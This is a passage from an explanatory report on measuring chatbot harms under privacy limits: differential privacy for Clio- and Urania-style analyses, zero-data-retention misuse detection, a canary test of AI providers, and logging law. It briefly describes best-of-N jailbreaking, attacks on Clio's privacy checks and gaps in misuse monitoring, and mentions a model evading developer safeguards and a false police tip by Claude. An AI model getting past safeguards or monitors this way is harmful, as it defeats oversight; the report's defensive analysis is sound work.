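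An attack on a chosen person looks impractical at that scale. Annamalai and colleagues' separate test of Clio's privacy checker is more worrying. The checker rejected none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Anthropic's original evidence that Clio protects privacy came from a similar checker, which found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations and in none of the final descriptions.

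### Differential privacy

Statistics about large groups can also expose individuals without any planted chats. Suppose a provider reports that 1,204 users discussed self-harm, and the figure falls to 1,203 after one user deletes her account. Anyone who knows that nothing else changed can infer that she had discussed self-harm.

Adding random noise to each figure prevents this, and differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006. Imagine running an analysis once with a person's data and once without. For every possible result,

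P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the data),

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. Many systems also add a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side, which roughly allows the limit to fail with that probability.

The limit applies whatever else an observer knows. For example, the observer might initially think there is a 1% chance that a person's data are in the analysis.

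| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest the 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 25 | 72 billion | almost 100% |

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on whether it covers one conversation or everything a user has written. If each conversation has an ε of 1, a user with 50 conversations may have an ε of 50, which gives hardly any protection.

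### Noise from a collector and noise on each device

If users trust the company, it can count their true answers and add noise only to the total. One user can change a count by at most 1, so the noise can be small however many users there are. The usual choice is Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

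If users don't trust the company, each device can add noise to its data before sending it. The simplest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot has encouraged the user to self-harm. At an ε of 1, the device sends the true answer with probability 73.1% and the opposite answer with probability 26.9%. The first probability is e times the second, as the definition requires. A "yes" therefore proves little about any one user, because the device may have reversed the answer.

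The company can still estimate the total, because it knows how often devices lie. If n users answer, it expects 0.269n "yes" answers even if nobody is affected, and each affected user raises that number by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. So

estimated affected users = (number of "yes" answers − 0.269n) / 0.462.

With 1 million users, about 268,941 would answer "yes" if nobody were affected, and 100 affected users would add about 46. The random answers give the number of "yes" answers a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 443, which becomes about 960 users in the estimate after dividing by 0.462. The company could easily get an estimate anywhere from −1,800 to 2,000, so it can't distinguish 100 affected users from none. A trusted collector would probably report a number between 97 and 103.

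Having more users makes common harms easier to detect, because the error from randomised response grows only with the square root of the number of users. With 100 million users, the error is about 9,600, so a harm that affected about one user in 5,000 would stand out clearly from zero. With 1 million users, the harm would have to affect about one in 500.

### How repeated questions use up the allowance

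If a trusted collector answered the same question 100 times, adding fresh noise each time, an analyst could average the answers and typically get within 0.14 of the true count. The ε values of separate answers therefore add up, so a company has to limit their total.

A company that wants 100 counts about the same users for a total ε of 1 can give each count an ε of 0.01. The noise that the collector adds to each count then has a standard deviation of about 140. With randomised response and 1 million users, the standard deviation would be about 100,000, which would make the counts useless for almost any harm.

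Counts for groups that don't overlap, such as users in different countries, can each use the full privacy allowance, because each person affects only one count. Analysing a figure that is already public uses none of it. More refined accounting can also keep the total below the simple sum of the ε values in exchange for a small δ. But monitoring harm requires repeated counts of the same people. If a company publishes a count every week, each with an ε of 1, the simple sum for someone who uses the service all year is 52.

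### Secure aggregation and protected hardware

A company can use secure aggregation to avoid the large error of randomised response without seeing anyone's true answer. It learns the total but none of the individual answers. In a simple version, two phones share a random number, such as 583. One adds it to its answer and the other subtracts it. Each message looks meaningless on its own, but the random number cancels out when the company adds the messages together.

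This kind of cancellation can fail if a phone loses its connection partway through, and Google's earlier systems needed phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer version in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. Small committees of phones then help the company decrypt only the noisy total. The noise is still necessary because exact totals could reveal someone, as the totals 1,204 and 1,203 did.

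The other way is protected hardware, the kind of sealed processor that some chat services use to keep conversations from their own operators. The chip also produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the program it is running, which outsiders can compare with the published code. But researchers regularly find ways to infer what is happening inside these chips, so Google combines the two methods to keep individual answers encrypted even if the hardware's protection fails. It is using this combination to measure how well Android's on-device safety classifiers work.

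| Arrangement | What the company sees | Whom or what users must trust | Typical error in one count of 1 million users at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | Every true answer | The company | 1.4 |
| Randomised response | A noisy answer from each user | Their own device | 960 |
| Secure aggregation with noise | The noisy total | The encryption and enough of the other devices | Can be close to 1.4 |
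| Protected hardware with noise | The noisy total | The chip and the published program | 1.4 |

Protected hardware can also run a language model, which is useful when the data are conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) presented a Google system that does this. A model interprets the text inside the protected hardware, and differential privacy protects the totals that come out (Tandon, 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*). According to slides published by USENIX, a computing association, Google's production version uses a small model and handles roughly 100,000 inputs at a time. A small model may label subtle harms poorly, and none of these methods corrects its mistakes.

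None of these methods prevents users from sending false data either. Someone who controls a device can change what it reports, and a person using a model for fraud has a reason to do so.

### Urania and its successors

Google's Urania applies differential privacy to a process much like Clio's. Liu and colleagues add noise when choosing the cluster centres, measuring each cluster's size and counting its keywords. A language model then writes the description from the keywords alone, so instructions hidden in a chat can't reach it at this stage.

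This protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared the topics in Urania's output with those in a version without privacy protection. The topic score was 0.72 with a combined ε of about 17 over all the stages. When they reduced ε to about 5, the score fell to 0.08 and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Yet Urania's summaries won 62% to 70% of comparisons judged by a language model. A private report can therefore read well while leaving out most of the topics, and a regulator who saw only the report could not tell.

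Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also helped design Urania, tried their attack on it with an ε of 25, which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee. The noise still gave some protection in practice. Depending on the models, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, the attack was right 58% to 100% of the time.

Later systems try to preserve more information. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose topics from noisy keyword counts. With a small privacy allowance, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. With no allowance, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. A plausible list of topics is therefore not evidence that anyone discussed them, so analysts also need the noisy counts. *SHIP* (2026) releases a privacy-protected table that preserves the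 links between attributes, so an analyst could check, for example, whether a harm is more common in one language than another.

Urania's clusters also change from one analysis to the next, which makes trends hard to follow. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) fixes the categories in advance so that counts remain comparable. The method can also protect everything a user wrote by limiting how much each user adds to the totals. But this limit can lead to harm being undercounted, since a fraudster with 500 conversations adds only ten to the count if the limit is ten per user. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and product reviews, so its performance on chatbot conversations is unknown.

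Very strong privacy guarantees are possible with enough data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling can make such a low ε practical, because a conversation outside the sample doesn't affect the result. If an analysis has an ε of 1 and each conversation has a 1 in 50 chance of being included, the effective ε is about 0.03. Urania's guarantee covers single conversations rather than whole users, so a user with 50 of the 2.1 million conversations could have an ε of up to 2.

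### What these statistics can and cannot measure

Noise added by a trusted collector is seldom the main source of error in a count of a common harm. If the invented provider published its count of 12,600 flags with an ε of 1, the noise would usually change the count by one or two, while about 7,000 of the flags are false alarms. The same method could supply exposure figures that incident databases lack, such as the number of conversations in which people ask for medical advice.

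Trends are also easy to see with a trusted collector. If harmful conversations in the provider's logs fell from 7,000 to 5,000 a month, the noise added by the collector would be far too small to hide the change. With randomised response on each of the 7 million conversations, each monthly estimate would have a standard deviation of about 2,500, so an estimated fall of 2,000 could easily be due to chance.

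Without a count, the provider can only guess that 1,000, 3,000 or 9,000 of the 3 million conversations under zero data retention (ZDR) were harmful. Even a very noisy count could narrow that range. Randomised response at an ε of 1 would give a count with a standard deviation of about 1,700. Ignoring detector errors, that is precise enough to distinguish 9,000 from the two lower guesses, but not to distinguish 1,000 from 3,000 reliably.

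Rare harms tend to disappear from these statistics because small clusters are dropped. A random sample of 250,000 of the provider's logged conversations would include about 250 harmful ones. If they were of ten kinds, with 25 conversations each, a minimum cluster size of 50 would hide every kind. Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, but then one description covers several activities. The company also plans a substantial increase in the minimum number of users per cluster, now that the Imperial College specialists have linked a cluster to a popular open-source project.

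Ordinary counts also don't show which conversations belong together. A spam campaign run from 200 accounts and 200 unrelated people asking for marketing help could produce the same number. Differentially private statistics can't provide evidence about a single conversation, because differential privacy requires the results to be almost equally likely whether or not that conversation took place.

### Relaxing the limits for safety work

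When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and skips the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam. It banned the accounts because the pattern across them broke its rules, even though no single conversation did.

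Clio also helped Anthropic find weaknesses in its other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often these detectors flagged each cluster with how concerning Claude judged it to be. The detectors often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

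When Anthropic removes the limits, false alarms can put people who have done nothing wrong in a suspicious cluster, and staff may then read their conversations. These users' privacy depends mainly on Anthropic's rules about who may look at the data and why. A company could use the same kind of search to find people with a particular illness or political opinion. Civil society experts whom Anthropic consulted also raised the issue of government access to the data.

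Some activity stays hidden even when the limits are relaxed. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic also excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements from these searches.

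## Detecting misuse when the provider keeps no content

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider discards the text of conversations, so it can't search across them. It can still run a detector on each request while the model is answering. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that these checks were not enough for their most capable models, but they disagreed about who should keep the text.

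### What ZDR contracts cover

OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention (ZDR). When its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image so that staff can review and report it, as the law requires.

A ZDR contract may not cover everything a customer does. Anthropic excludes beta products unless it has agreed otherwise, and files uploaded through its Files API stay on its servers until the customer deletes them. An analyst who treats all of a ZDR customer's activity as unlogged would overlook these records.

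### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) for other models. It then deletes the text unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

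Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. OpenAI agrees about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Axios reported her view that seeing both conversations together might reveal a cyberattack.

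Stored context can turn weak evidence of misuse into strong evidence. Suppose the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 1,000, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such request raises the odds to 2 to 1,000, which is too low to act on. If each request is independent evidence, ten from the same user multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the user about as likely to be an attacker as not. Twenty raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. If the detector keeps no record of earlier requests, its estimate stays at 2 to 1,000 however many the user sends.

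However, the evidence is rarely independent. A security professional testing an employer's defences might send the same 20 requests as an attacker, so someone still has to sort attackers from testers even when the detector has more context.

A provider could try to avoid storing text by keeping only a running score for each account. That would work in this calculation, but it would fail in Houze's example if the first question looked harmless when it arrived, because the provider would no longer have the first question's text when the second made it suspicious.

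### Why regulated customers objected

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, the company acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

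These customers often had no easy way to comply. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them and found that they must notify their own customers and update contracts when another company starts storing confidential data. Rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. An outside reviewer who opened a flagged conversation could break those rules, even if the flag was correct.

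Customers also have reason to doubt that a 30-day retention limit will always hold, since the 2025 preservation order overrode OpenAI's. If a provider keeps no copy of the content, thieves and courts cannot obtain one from it.

### The two alternatives

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions without showing their text to OpenAI's staff. The customer stores the text on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it for the customer, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can then share content with OpenAI to appeal or help an investigation.

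Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the launch of its public beta in November. Automated systems read a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's cloud account and look for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. Each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage.

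| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company supplying the model | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the text, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the detector reads | Up to 30 days of prompts and responses | Related prompts and responses | A rolling window of prompts and responses |
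| Who gets the full alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| What the model's developer learns | The content of flagged conversations that its staff review | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |

The last column describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option turned on. Customers choose separately whether to store the text, hold the keys and exclude Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic may also have less access to the data than the table suggests, because for Amazon Bedrock and deployments managed by Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its systems.

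The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under it, the latest two added on November 9. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal applications until they move to the new system. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, including for misuse.

Both alternatives depend on software that can read the text but cannot pass it to the provider's staff. Encryption alone does not ensure this, because the detector needs readable text. One possible safeguard is the protected hardware that Google uses for private statistics. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such infrastructure, argues for this approach in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among its difficulties. An update could change what the detector looks for or reports, so customers would need a way to check each new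 version.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that the system follows patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. The August announcement does not give error rates or explain how the detector gets access to encrypted text.

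Sending the full alert to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief. But if the customer is a fraudulent company misusing the model, it learns from the alert that its activity has been noticed. OpenAI could still close the account based on the category and severity. Anthropic's filters that check requests as they arrive also run on ZDR traffic, but with less context.

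### What a provider can learn from alerts alone

Suppose the invented provider uses a system like these for its 3 million ZDR conversations and receives 5,400 alerts in a month, each with only a category and severity. If the detector is as accurate as it is on logged traffic, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the usual correction for detector error gives about 3,000 harmful conversations. Without the alerts, the provider would know only that the number lies between 0 and 3 million.

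But the provider cannot confirm that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of traffic. If specificity is only 99.85% on the zero-data-retention traffic, the same alerts imply about 1,100 harmful conversations.

With logged traffic, the provider could settle this by having reviewers read the text behind 1,000 alerts. OpenAI's staff can't do that, because they do not see the text even when the system flags it. They can read only what customers choose to share, and customers have more reason to share false alarms, which clear them, than real misuse. Suppose 2,400 of the 5,400 alerts are correct and 3,000 are false. If customers share 40% of the false alerts and 5% of the correct ones, the provider sees 1,200 false alarms and 120 real cases. It would conclude that 9% of alerts are correct, when the true share is 44%, and would estimate about 600 harmful conversations instead of 3,000.

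Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer is useful for confirming misuse and clearing false positives. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that reviewer works for the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that regulated firms would have to staff the alert queue themselves. Neither company has announced that customers must report which alerts were correct. A yes or no for each alert would reveal little confidential information and would let the provider estimate the precision of its alerts, if customers answered honestly and used the same definition of misuse.

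The child abuse exception lets OpenAI check its flags in one category under ZDR. Staff review the flagged images, so they can calculate what share show abuse, but they cannot tell how many images of abuse the detector missed.

To find unflagged misuse of any kind, someone has to read a sample of unflagged conversations, and under both alternatives only the customer can do that. The announcements don't mention such sampling. Anthropic's 30-day rule does not clearly solve this either, because the company describes human review mainly as a response to flags. But a provider could send known attacks through its own accounts and measure what share of them it flags, without exposing any customer's text.

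Comparing cases across customers is also hard. Suppose an attacker steals keys from five customers and sends four of the suspicious requests from the earlier calculation through each customer's account. A detector confined to one customer's storage would put the odds of an attack at 16 to 1,000, while a detector that could combine all 20 requests would put them at about 1,000 to 1. Both companies describe detection across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether this can combine the accounts of different customers. Even if all five customers received alerts, with the same category and severity, those alerts wouldn't show whether there was one attacker or five.

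A better detector could find old cases only in text that still exists. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store their data under their own retention policies. A bank that keeps logs for years could investigate incidents discovered long after Anthropic's 30-day retention period, but a company that keeps them for a week would lose most of that evidence. The announcements do not cover whether the provider can run a new detector over old text, or whether it would learn the results. Pogorelec also reported that the stored conversations are not used to train classifiers, so the provider cannot retrain the detector directly on its mistakes in this traffic.

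### Dragos's test with planted prompts

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies keep their zero-data-retention (ZDR) promises, because a deleted prompt and a secretly stored one look the same to the customer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the industrial security company Dragos used bait to find out who was reading prompts.

*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent almost two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Because each secret appeared in only one request, its later use showed which request someone had read and how it had been sent. The researchers reported tracing about 2,000 routes between customers and models. Some routes passed through several companies,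 each of which could read the whole prompt and response.

The most serious finding was that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, which Dragos did not name. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, in late October, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods. Those requests contained about 200 Amazon keys, and the attackers tested some of them within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

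In two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention (ZDR). An attacker can copy a request as it arrives, so this does not prove that the providers broke their promise to delete prompts. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post on the test, notes that some of the stolen keys were in requests that had been rejected before any model ran.

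On an unnamed marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request, some sellers read the prompts just by turning on request logging. Customers may not know that such a seller is involved, since one routing service was sending traffic to the marketplace without disclosing it.

The clearest evidence that a company's own systems ignored privacy settings concerns an unnamed Chinese AI lab. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection".

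MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described similar behaviour on November 24, though Dragos had not named the company. Its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) ones, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some. MiniMax disabled the mechanism where it had confirmed the problem, and reported no evidence that anyone had disclosed the prompts or responses to third parties. If that account is complete, the monitoring kept part of the content that customers had asked providers not to keep.

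OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the model-routing service had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for one model. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. The test found no breach of OpenRouter itself. The announcement links to notices from three hosting companies, Novita, Phala and Together, but does not name the removed providers. The removed providers may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached.

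These results cannot show how often providers break ZDR promises. A planted secret reveals a copy only if someone uses it, so a provider that stored every prompt but never used the secrets would pass the test. A link that software opens while handling a request is weaker evidence of storage than one it opens days later. McDaniel reported that some automated systems returned to the links after two or three days, so something had kept at least the link. OpenRouter is adapting the method for regular use, and repeated tests should catch more thieves and careless providers, but they will not show that the remaining providers delete what they receive.

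## What the law requires to be logged

Zero data retention (ZDR) is lawful because few laws require AI companies to keep records of ordinary use. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires logs from systems it classifies as high-risk. California and New York require companies to report certain serious incidents once they know of them, which companies can do without keeping logs.

### High-risk systems in the EU

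A system can be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or identifying people by their faces. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it professionally. A general chatbot is not high-risk on either ground, but under Article 25, a company that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

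*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to spotting risks or major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider largely decides which events those are. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or responses, and for most systems it doesn't require an entry for every use.

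The rules are more specific for systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input behind every match, and who checked the result. Suppose cameras at a railway station compare 50,000 faces with a police watchlist and report 20 matches, of which staff reject 15. An analyst could use the log to calculate the system's precision (25% of its matches were correct) but not its sensitivity, because the log would contain no trace of wanted people the system failed to recognise. The log also wouldn't have to show how many people walked past.

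*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from supervision that no one actually carries out. For example, if a recruiter approves every ranking without reading it, an ordinary log would show the approvals but not that the rankings went unread.

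### Six months, starting in December 2027

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Authorities can demand a provider's logs, but the Act gives outside researchers no similar right.

The condition about control makes ZDR possible under the Act even in high-risk uses. A company that sells recruitment software can keep the required logs itself while its language model supplier keeps nothing.

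Six months is long enough for harms that are discovered quickly, as in the earlier example, where the average delay was 45 days. If the average were 450 days, by the same calculation only 33% of incidents would still have logs when they were discovered. Discrimination in hiring may well be closer to the second case, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision.

Nobody has to keep these logs yet. The requirement was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 111(2) also exempts systems already on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant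 for public authorities must eventually comply. A hiring tool sold in 2027 and left mostly unchanged might therefore never need a log.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to measure harm. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the systems' lifetime, including data from deployers, to check that the systems still comply with the Act. The article doesn't require providers to publish a rate of harm or estimate what is missing from their data.

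It is less clear when Article 72 and the incident rules in Article 73 start to apply. Both are in Chapter IX, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. But the two articles apply only to providers of high-risk systems, a class defined in Chapter III, so they probably have little effect before December 2027.

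### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

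Without adequate logs, a provider may struggle to establish that link. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses loans to people in one district. If the log has only the refusals and not the data behind them, the provider may be unable to tell whether the model is faulty or the district has many poor borrowers.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the 2026 postponement of the high-risk duties did not delay them. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose such a risk. The article covers the models behind the leading chatbots, even when the chatbots themselves aren't high-risk, but it doesn't require providers to log conversations.

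The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release. The Code lists "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs as one example method, alongside user feedback, bug bounties and watching public forums. A signatory can therefore choose methods that involve no logging.

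The Code's incident reports cover what happened, the harm, the model's role and, where known, the root cause. They also cover patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Signatories must keep this documentation for at least five years. This requirement preserves the records of a known incident, but not conversations the company deleted before anyone noticed the problem.

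### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

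The incident report can be very short. According to the statute text on CounselStack, a legal database, it contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list doesn't include the number of users or conversations. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The state receives these conclusions about risk but not the logs behind them.

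Most of the harms in the earlier examples would not qualify. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that helps with thousands of small frauds or encourages a single user to self-harm falls outside that definition. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, so it would probably count only if someone could show that the model had evaded safeguards.

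New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and now closely follows California's law. It covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers now define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the threshold as $500 million. The incident report has the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that the deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's, and that a new state office can make further rules.

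| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Log of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Relevant events, from December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Optional |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None |

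A developer that never searches for incidents has few to report, and neither state's law requires it to keep the conversations it would need to search.

### China and South Korea

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including companies that run online AI services, to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record how the network is operating and any security events, so they don't have to contain the text of conversations. Under the country's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The measures also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping inputs that could identify a user.

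Another Chinese rule, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content. If a user asks, a provider may supply content without a visible label, but it must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months. This duty is unusually targeted because the log covers the content most likely to deceive people later.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer high-impact AI, in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must create and keep documents showing what they did to make it safe. A company could have all of these documents without knowing how often its system failed.

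### Limits from data protection law

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts logging. Its data minimisation principle lets a company process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle lets the company keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR gives extra protection to details about health, religion or sexuality.

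A logging duty can be lawful under the GDPR, which allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it, provided the law behind the obligation serves a public interest and is proportionate. A user can't insist that the company erase a log it must keep, but the company can keep only what the obligation covers. Article 19 of the AI Act lets data protection law change the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

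A provider can treat the parts of a log differently. It might keep the time, model version and error code of each event for six months, replace the user's name with a code, and delete the text sooner if it isn't needed for traceability. The coded data are still personal data if someone can link the code back to the user. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous totals, so a company can keep exposure counts, such as its monthly number of conversations, forever. Privacy law therefore doesn't explain why these counts are missing.

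In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, but not the content of messages, for between six months and two years. The court objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and set too few limits on access to the records. A law requiring every chatbot company to keep all conversations would face the same objections, and the data would be much more revealing.

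The AI Act does not require logging for a general chatbot, so a provider that keeps logs needs another legal basis. It can often argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing misuse, but it must weigh that interest against users' privacy. Keeping all logs in case a future researcher finds them useful would be hard to defend.

### Draft standards for the contents of a log

Because Article 12 is so general, companies will probably look to technical standards for the details. Two are being prepared: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it for the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached the final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's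 standards portal, still listed both as under development in July. It also listed a planned standard on the data AI incident reports should contain.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft from the European Committee for Standardization, describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry: the system's operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks and users' requests. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by a German engineering association, summarises the required fields:

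- Error codes, messages, severity, impact and the state of the system.
- What failed, any retries or fallbacks, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered.
- Timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

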